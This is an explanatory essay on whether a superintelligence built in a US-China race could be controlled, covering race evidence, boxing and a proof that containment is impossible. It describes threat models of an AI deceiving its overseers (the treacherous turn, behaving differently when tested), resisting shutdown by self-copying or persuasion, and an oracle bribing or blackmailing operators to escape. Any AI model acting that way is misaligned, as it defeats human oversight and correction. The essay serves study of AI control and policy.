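# Could a superintelligence built in a military race be contained or controlled?

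## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

A superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but writers on AI and on international relations warn that states competing for military advantage, especially the United States and China, might build one in a hurry and then fail to control it.

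*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still calls superintelligence "only a theoretical possibility" in October 2026. But AI agents that write software already play a crucial part in building new AI, and the leading models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. A few researchers say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, has already arrived, and many more expect it within a decade.

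### Terms

A system that outdid the best physicists, programmers, negotiators and generals, each at their own work, would be a superintelligence. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess would not, because it can only play chess. AGI requires less capability than superintelligence, but much of the writing on races concerns AGI because the step from one to the other might be short.

It could be short if there is an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI systems improve AI systems. For example, a model might work out a better way to train models, and the resulting model might find a better way still. Rendall and colleagues add that the loop could extend from software to chips and to the factories that make them. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Whether an explosion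 happens depends largely on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent than it already is. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, restates it as claiming that the explosion follows because recalcitrance is low, and objects that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could measure.

Control is people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop a system. An operator who can switch a program off today, but not once it has spread to other machines, has only temporary control. One route to control is containment, which means limiting what a system can reach or affect, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection. A well-contained system could do little harm even if its aims were terrible. The other route is alignment, which means making a system's aims match those its makers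 intend. A well-aligned system might be safe without containment. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 article, gives an example of alignment going wrong: developers train a machine to pick strawberries, but it learns to pick the nearest red object, and the mistake shows only when it encounters red peppers.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, for instance because it has copied itself to computers that its owners cannot find. Definitions vary. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes models that depart so far from their authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the results. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and takes two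 senses from ordinary usage: a thing stops working according to set rules or human wishes, or people lose their ability to manage it. The first sense is milder and can apply without the second, as when a delivery robot takes the wrong road but still stops when someone presses a button.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition, which requires advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". The American atomic monopoly of the 1940s is a common but doubtful example. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union,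 which had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

Dominating rivals is harder now that they have nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would leave rivals at one state's mercy, from lesser superweapons, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear deterrent intact. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a leader in AI could get that far ahead, since a competitor able to steal the finished model could keep catching up.

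A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make its rivals less secure and prompt them to respond. A race is a competition in which each side hurries because it fears that the other will be first, and that fear may be unfounded. In the late 1950s, American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was outpacing them in nuclear-capable missiles, so they enlarged their own programme. By the early 1960s it was clear that the "missile gap" was a myth and that the United States was ahead.

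### Origins

The idea that machines might take control from people goes back at least to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler. The mathematician Norbert Wiener took it up in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that a machine can escape human supervision without being cleverer than people. If it acts faster than they can understand what it is doing, their criticism may come long after it could have mattered. His evidence was limited to programs that learned checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, could beat the people who had programmed them.

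Wiener also saw that an off switch is not enough, because someone has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signal from them about his position. He concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want. This is essentially what is now called the alignment problem, and Wiener applied it to war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use war games. If the rules for victory in the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive.

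The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from another mathematician, Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, which could do the same. In a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints, Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He still wanted it built soon, and his paper begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

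Half a century later, Bostrom (2014) gave reasons in *Superintelligence* to distrust an obedient system. A system whose aims conflict with its sponsor's might hide the conflict until it had grown too strong for anyone to resist, and then act on its own aims. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. If he is right, a system's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

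*Superintelligence 28*, part of Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes his chapter's account of races between projects. When several teams are close to success and the first stands to gain the most, each may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Grace adds that winning would be worth nothing to a team that spent nothing on safety, so in many models competition reduces safety below the level one would want but doesn't eliminate it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted in the same guide that a simple arms-race model fits the facts, because customers may reward careful firms and some kinds of AI may need safety to work well. Formal models of the race have since made these disagreements more precise.

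### The argument in four steps

Put together, these ideas make an argument:

1. A superintelligence would be hard to control.
2. A race shortens the time, and reduces the care, that developers give to controlling it.
3. A failure might be irreversible, and it would harm the winner of the race and the loser alike.
4. So everyone could lose the race.

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that someone could always pull the plug, which is many people's first reply to step 1. A system can achieve almost any aim better if it keeps running, so a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent a shutdown. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on. It would not need malice or consciousness to do this. How likely this is remains open. In a 2023 review of the evidence, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident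 either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Two later questions bear on this step: whether a system far more capable than its makers could be contained or controlled, and what the AI break-ins of 2026 showed about containment.

Step 2 depends on the claim by Rendall and colleagues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. If they are right, a race favours whoever takes less care. It also draws money and people away from safety research, and it encourages rivals to keep secret information that might have protected them both. Brundage's point about careful firms counts against this step, which applies only if states are in fact racing. So we need to find out whether states are racing to build superintelligence and whether competition makes developers take less care.

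The third step distinguishes this argument from ordinary warnings about haste. People can learn from most accidents and try again, as when engineers redesign a reactor after a fire. They could not do this with a system that could block every attempt to correct it. Such a system would be no more obedient to the state that built it than to any other, so being first would offer no protection. However, IST expects that loss of control would probably not happen overnight, which might leave time for warnings. How well earlier dangerous technologies were contained is evidence of whether people usually get a second chance. Whether racing is in a state's own interest depends largely on how widely the harm from a failure would be shared.

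Step 4 is only a claim about what "could" happen, and the argument doesn't include any probabilities. For example, if each of the first three steps had a 50% chance of being true and the three were independent, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. They are probably not independent, since a system that is hard to control is also likely to be hard to recover from, and that would raise the chance.

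The fear of losing control also doesn't settle what to do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who favours racing, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. On this view, the fear is a reason to get far ahead. Those who want to prevent a race must show that something else would work better, so it matters whether the threat of sabotage could hold a race back, and whether states could agree not to race and check that others complied.

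### Three dangers

People who warn of an AI race often have different disasters in mind. Rendall and colleagues distinguish three: a rival wins, the race causes a war, or the system escapes control.

If a rival wins the race, the danger is that the rival controls the technology, which may work exactly as its makers intend. This danger depends on whether a decisive strategic advantage is attainable. It also depends on one's point of view. For most of the world, either superpower might be the rival, and Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

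A war could start before anyone had built a superintelligence, because expecting one might be enough to provoke it. Unlike planes and missiles, AI is hard to count, so two governments could look at the same balance of power and each conclude that it would win. A state that saw its rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion might strike while it still could. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. But governments that mistakenly feared a first strike could still be quick to attack in a crisis.

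A superintelligence could escape control even if a single developer built it in peacetime with no competitors. A race adds to this risk only by making carelessness more likely. Past arms races offer no real precedent for such an escape, because no earlier weapon could pursue its own aims.

Treating the three worries as one hides the fact that a remedy for one can make another worse. Someone who fears only a rival's victory has good reason to hurry, but hurrying makes an escape more likely and may also raise the risk of war. Sabotaging a rival's project might delay a dangerous system but also start a war. The worries also call for different evidence. When an AI system breaks out of a test, we learn something about containment but almost nothing about which country is ahead.

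Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that the superpowers are racing yet. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but China, at least in public, does not talk or act like a state trying to reach superintelligence first.

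## Are states racing to build superintelligence?

An AI race between the United States and China can mean that their armed forces are competing to make better use of AI, or that the two states are competing to build a superintelligence first. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, drew a similar distinction in testimony to Congress. He argued that one race with China is for a commercial, military and geopolitical edge, which great powers have competed for before. The other is for superintelligence, which he said gets less attention because it has no precedent.

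There is good evidence that armed forces are competing to adopt AI, but much less that governments are racing to build superintelligence. Most of the evidence for the second race consists of American statements and the declared plans of companies. Evidence of one race doesn't establish the other, because an army can buy thousands of drones that choose their own targets without trying to build superintelligence, and a company can try to build superintelligence without any military purpose.

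### Armed forces

Armed forces automated some decisions to fire long before modern AI. Since at least the 1980s, some air defences have had an automatic mode for use when missiles arrive too fast for people to respond. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said he expects machines to control more and more of the fighting over several decades. Eventually, he expects swarms of thousands of drones to face each other along a whole front, with commanders able to give only general directions, like a coach on the sidelines.

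Scharre says few American officers want this, but an enemy could force it on them. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. A similar race for speed in high-frequency trading led to sudden crashes that nobody intended. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too wildly, but Scharre knows of no equivalent for war.

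He nevertheless denies that there is an arms race in spending, because AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget. He calls the contest with China an "adoption competition". He argues that in most military revolutions, such as those involving tanks and aeroplanes, getting the technology first has mattered less than working out what to do with it. If he is right, a country that receives a new model six months late may lose little, provided its officers use it better. Superintelligence would be an exception if it gave its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. The 1% figure also leaves out what private companies spend on developing the models that the Pentagon later buys.

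China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has also sought to use AI to make decisions faster and so act before its adversaries can, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for people. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither government put this in its written statements after the meeting.

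The Pentagon gets its most capable models from private developers. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic also makes a separate family of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers. According to the South Korean OhmyNews article *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, Anthropic adjusted these models to refuse less often when they handle classified material.

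In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute is evidence that the armed forces badly want frontier models and that they do not run a comparable project of their own, since a government with its own leading system would have less reason to fight a supplier over terms of use.

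### American statements about winning

The clearest official call for a race to AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund the program through long-term contracts with leading private AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

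The recommendation did not itself create a government programme. The following spring, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that advocates a larger role for government, still described an effort that private laboratories led and foreign spies could easily get into. The report alleges that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them, though it does so while arguing for tighter security. Even if the allegation is wrong, few people would describe these laboratories as secret in the way that Los Alamos was.

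The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, aims mainly for American dominance of the AI industry, which a government could pursue without believing that superintelligence is possible. The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It promises to remove regulations that stand in the way, and its measures include faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies.

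Others in Washington described higher stakes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) set out the argument that America's economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI, and added that some people also feared for Western liberal democracy. The rivalry predates Trump's second term. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that the last three US administrations all regarded China as America's most important competitor in AI, though they differed in emphasis.

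Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) recounts, and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term. So when he said in Shenzhen that November that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", he meant AI in general, not a superintelligence in the usual sense or a programme to build one. In the same period he called the technology "almost completely good", said that "we have to watch it", and rejected any "globalist regulation" of it. An official in Beijing who read only the headlines might still conclude that the United States was racing to build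 superintelligence.

Not all American politicians want to win such a race. That same month, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called on Congress to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

### China's plans

Chinese policy focuses mostly on using AI throughout the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an initiative called "AI Plus". *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the initiative aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan endorse AI Plus and urge the country to take the lead in industrial applications of AI. Such targets measure how widely AI is used, for example by factories to schedule deliveries, so a laboratory's secret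 breakthrough would count towards them only once other people used it.

Some Chinese scholars think the American approach is a mistake. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di expects an American "AI bubble" to burst and considers China's AI industry more resilient. An introduction to his essay describes the American pursuit of superintelligence as "messianic" and says China's leaders have so far preferred to encourage particular uses of AI. But it calls Xi Jinping's faith that AI can solve China's problems just as messianic, and warns that China may have its own bubble.

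China emphasises adopting AI, but it also cares who leads. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, published in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of a government research academy, cites Xi as calling faster development of AI a strategic question for China. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an industry survey by the journal's economics desk and a research institute, places China in the first tier of AI countries and at a "critical window". In October the journal published the engineer Liu Yunjie's proposal for a fast network connecting China's computing centres, which Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* translates in part. Liu warns that a shortage of computing power would hold back AI, smart manufacturing and even national defence.

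The authors write about competition, sometimes urgently, but they want China to have a strong AI industry that foreigners cannot cut off. None of the passages calls for building a superintelligence before the United States does. When Xi visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia that month, he praised its growth but warned against disorderly expansion and wasteful competition. He would have less reason to worry about building too many data centres if he thought that the first country to build a superintelligence would rule the world.

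### Chinese companies

Some of China's companies are more ambitious than its planners. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" at a conference in Hangzhou. *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a note from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this public embrace of AGI and superintelligence as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications.

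Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, went into more detail in a letter to his staff in July 2026. According to OhmyNews, he promised that for two years the company would put AGI ahead of short-term profit. One of his goals is a model that writes its own code, prepares its own data and trains itself. He suspects that American companies are building clusters of one or two million chips for exactly this purpose. He also argues that superintelligence would not require any single model to surpass people. If the number of human-level systems that the world could run grew tenfold each year, there might be 100 million of them in five years. Since they would share what they learned at no cost, he thinks the whole group would amount to a superintelligence. (Tenfold growth over five years is a 100,000-fold increase, so his figure implies a starting point of about a thousand systems.)

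Tang is not alone. South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American ones on self-improving AI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Alibaba's roadmap and Tang's letter are at least partial exceptions. A roadmap can also be marketing, since Chinese companies have reason to impress investors, so it matters whether they have the chips and money to follow these plans. Liu Yunjie admits that China is short of advanced chips.

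### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

Chinese officials and scholars have promoted AI but also warned about it. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who argued that safety should come first because people might be unable to understand or control a superintelligence. The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own.

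State Security Minister Chen Yixin published a much more official warning in September 2026. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* reports that he was mostly worried that hostile people might use AI to spread political rumours with deepfakes, gather secrets, or find and exploit flaws in software. He also complained that countries ahead in AI might use national security as an excuse to control technology and monopolise standards. These are reasons for China to want AI that it controls, and someone who accepted them could easily conclude that China should go faster.

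In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi* went further and described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If China's leaders believe it, they share the main fear of people in the West who want to avoid a race.

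Readers disagree about how official the article is. Some take it as the journal's own opinion and see no change of policy in it. Its central term, *zhineng baofa*, can mean an intelligence explosion in Good's sense or, more loosely, a burst of progress in AI. As jacquesthibs points out, the article does not call for slowing down. The other articles that *Qiushi* published in 2026, by Yu, Liu and the journal's own economics desk, all pressed for faster development. The November warning probably means that the Party now permits open discussion of the danger in its most authoritative journal, but it does not show that the Party has decided to do anything about it.

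An American proposal to slow AI development drew hostile reactions in China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called for a more measured pace. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian article based on *Newsweek*'s reporting, says the nationalist tabloid *Global Times* accused him of a "hidden agenda" against China's AI industry. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible.

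### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to match the best American model's score. In early 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The method can only compare models that outsiders can test, so it may miss models that either side has built but not released.

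Americans nevertheless keep saying that China is catching up. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this is often because they mistake resources for results. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and the limit on Chinese AI is a shortage of advanced chips and memory. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, though people point to prominent researchers who have gone home to China. China's supposed advantage in data is also doubtful, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries begin by training on much the same, mostly Western, internet.

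The size of the gap matters to Amodei because he thinks it limits how far the democracies can safely slow down. Suppose the lead is seven months and China continues at the same speed. American developers would lose their lead in seven months if they stopped completely, or in fourteen if they worked at half speed. But the lead might last longer if Chinese developers depend partly on learning from American models, because an American slowdown would then slow China too.

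Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In practice the answer seemed to be "the larger, the better", so no lead would ever justify slowing down. She concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical. That conclusion may be too quick, because if an intelligence explosion is possible, a few months could matter enormously, and someone who feared one would have reason to want a larger lead whatever the benchmarks showed.

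We can tell from the gap who is ahead, but not who is racing. China might be seven months behind because it is trying as hard as it can with too few chips, or because its leaders have other priorities.

### Reasons to doubt that there is a race

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter by Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that there is little evidence that China is sprinting towards superintelligence, and that the story is dangerous because people may act on it. Rendall and colleagues cite his work and share his doubts.

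American trade policy supports the sceptics up to a point. In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told *The New York Times* that the decision was "nuts". It would be a strange decision for a government that believed it was racing China to build a weapon that could end all rivalry.

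Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the chip sales to China on these grounds. It argues that the critics' fears depend on superintelligence being close, and that if it isn't, strict controls mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. But it also claims that AI progress had reached a plateau, and the systems of 2026 have made that claim outdated. The administration may also have thought that selling chips would help America win by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and it still restricts China's access to the best chips. So although the sales are good evidence that Washington is not treating AI like the atomic bomb, they do little to show that it doesn't care who leads.

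The general lack of secrecy also suggests that states are not racing to build superintelligence. Physicists on the Manhattan Project did not publish their designs, but Zhipu lets anyone, including Americans, download and use its GLM-5.2 model under a very permissive licence. American companies keep their best models' inner workings secret, but they announce the models publicly and sell access to them. Nobody can rule out a secret programme from newspapers and policy papers, but one might be hard to hide for long because it would presumably need many of the same chips, engineers and data centres that companies compete for in public.

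### Private developers

The Manhattan Project is also a poor model because companies, not governments, build the leading AI systems. This makes it harder to say whether states are racing, since companies could build a superintelligence in a contest that no government had decided to join. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with China, so they would have commercial reasons to hurry even under a perfect truce between Washington and Beijing.

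It also means governments steer the contest indirectly, through contracts, export licences, permits and regulation. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how awkward this can be for a state that wants the technology on its own terms. Companies in China are less able to refuse their government. In his letter, Tang promised to build human ethics and national law into the foundations of Zhipu's models, so that the AI would be loyal to the country's laws. Still, as far as outsiders can tell, the Party did not choose Zhipu's technical goals.

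Private developers can benefit from talk of a race between states. If American officials believe that China is close behind, a company can argue that a rule that slows it down would help China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may well believe this, and it could be true even though it helps his company. But because companies have an interest in such claims, their leaders' statements deserve less weight than the measured gap between the two countries or what governments spend.

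### How believing in a race could start one

The sceptics' evidence offers limited reassurance, because one side can start a race by hurrying if that frightens the other into joining. The United States built missiles in response to the "missile gap" of the 1950s, a supposed Soviet lead that did not exist.

Something like this may be happening with AI. American officials announce that they intend to win, restrict China's access to chips and, according to the Fudan centre, have reportedly considered banning Chinese models. Chinese writers cite such restrictions as a reason to build an industry that nobody can cut off, and Americans cite the results as evidence that China is racing. Each government might believe that it was only reacting. Qian describes part of the mechanism, in which people afraid of losing the race notice the facts that confirm their fear and treat a Chinese plan as though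 China had already carried it out.

Intelligence agencies can also be misled about a rival's plans. Scharre describes a Soviet system from the 1980s called VRYAN, which was supposed to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. The KGB judged its officers partly on how much information they sent in, so they sent in a lot, much of it worthless. An agency that rewarded its analysts for finding signs of a secret Chinese or American superintelligence project might likewise collect a lot of worthless evidence.

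Those who believe that a race is under way can fairly reply that it is riskier for the United States to wrongly assume China isn't racing than to wrongly assume it is. The first mistake could lead to Chinese domination, while the second would lead to some unnecessary haste. But if haste could also lead to a loss of control, the second mistake might be as harmful as the first.

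## Could a system far more capable than its makers be contained or controlled?

The harm a race could do depends partly on how hard a superintelligence would be to control. If a sealed computer could contain one safely, even a hasty developer might make mistakes without causing serious harm. Nobody has a superintelligence to experiment on, so both sides of the debate rely on general arguments, a proof about computer programs, and experiments with much weaker models.

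### Boxing

Bostrom divides control methods into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The best-known form of capability control is boxing, which isolates the system physically or cuts off its flow of information. Besides disconnecting it from any network, its operators might give it few sensors and no machinery to operate, or even put it in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

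A superintelligence completely sealed off from the world would be safe but useless. It might discover a cure for cancer, but nobody could read the result. Any output that someone reads gives the system a way to affect the world through that person.

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, found considerable difficulties in controlling even an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. An oracle that understood people well enough might pretend to be benevolent, or bribe or blackmail its operators into releasing it. Its answers might also have side effects that nobody noticed. For example, an oracle asked to design a factory could produce an excellent design for one that ran on software only the oracle understood.

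Operators can restrict how much a system communicates. An oracle limited to yes-or-no answers has little room to manipulate anyone, but it also can't propose a new drug. Someone else has to think of the drug and ask whether it is toxic. The oracle can still convey substantial information over repeated questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one option from about a million.

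The trade-off is worse for some tasks than others. A mathematical proof can be extremely valuable, and a simple program can check it without anyone trusting or even reading what the system wrote. Boxing might work fairly well for a system that only proves theorems. It works much worse for advice that people can test only by acting on it.

### Military uses

Much of what armed forces want from AI is advice that is hard to check before acting on it. A general who asks where the enemy will attack can check the answer only by waiting, and by then it may be too late. Weapons make the problem worse because a system that guides them has to act on the world directly. If it also has to react faster than people can, nobody can review each output before it takes effect.

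War would also make Bostrom's other forms of capability control harder to use. One is stunting, which means running a system on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data. A government that feared a rival's system would be reluctant to handicap its own. Another is the tripwire, which shuts a system down automatically when it shows signs of danger. Commanders might make the tripwire less sensitive for fear that it would shut the system down during a battle, and an enemy would have good reason to try to trigger it.

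A military system also has enemies who want to corrupt it. Rendall and colleagues note that adversaries can manipulate today's leading models with cleverly chosen inputs, so isolation has to keep hostile messages out as well as keep the system in. They also cite a scenario by Lukas Gloor in which a superintelligence sends its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promises to help them dominate the world. A system trying to escape would have more potential allies among rival states than in a united world.

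Military control has some advantages, though. Armed forces have long experience of running secret networks kept off the internet, and they can use a system for some useful work, such as designing equipment, without giving it control of anything. Kitsch Liao, the Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". But he said there were still no concrete scenarios for how such errors could start or escalate a war.

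### A proof about harmful programs

Some computer scientists have argued that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) made the best-known argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. They assume that engineers have already solved the hardest practical problems and can define precisely what counts as harming people, then ask whether a program could inspect any other program and determine whether that program would do harm.

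Their proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this in every case. Suppose someone had written a perfect halting checker. A programmer could then write a program that ran the checker on its own code and did the opposite of what the checker predicted, running forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program, so it can't be perfect.

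Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would give us a perfect halting checker:

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms people.
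3. T only computes and has no contact with the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone itself. The new program therefore does harm if T stops, and otherwise does none.
4. Run Harm on the new program. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

For example, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that there is no such number. To decide whether "run T, then do harm" is dangerous, Harm would have to settle the conjecture.

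A perfect containment system would have to let harmless programs run and block all harmful ones. It would need Harm to do this, so it cannot exist either. Applying this result to superintelligence requires assuming that such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as its input.

Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, a more general result from 1953 about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which uses much the same trick of attaching the property to a program that may or may not stop. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from the theorem that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence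 had arrived. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes their use of it.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but we can still prove that some particular programs are safe. For example, we can show that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless.

The busy beaver, an example from the paper, illustrates the difference. It is a very simple program that, for a given number of internal states, writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper was written, the best known program with five states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and researchers believed that about 40 others would never stop but couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that the record-holder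 was a busy beaver. People were able to solve the five-state case even though the general problem is unsolvable.

A checker can also block every program that it can't prove safe. This is possible, but it brings back the trade-off of boxing, since the most cautious checker would block everything. Or engineers can limit the program itself, for example by stopping it after a million steps, which guarantees that it halts. The halting problem is solvable in principle for any computer with a fixed amount of memory, but this is little practical help, because a computer with only 300 bits of memory has 2<sup>300</sup> (about 10<sup>90</sup>) possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

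Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But they point out that developers could instead build a model from operations already proved to be aligned, and design it so that it always stops after finitely many steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this sort of reply. They write that engineers do prove some programs correct, for instance in train scheduling, but only for very restricted programs and inputs. A machine that could help with epidemics or poverty would need powerful sensors and would have to cope with the whole world. But I find no such limit in the theorem itself.

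That claim is about how hard the engineering would be. It is more worrying than the theorem because nobody has come close to proving that a large neural network will behave safely in the open world.

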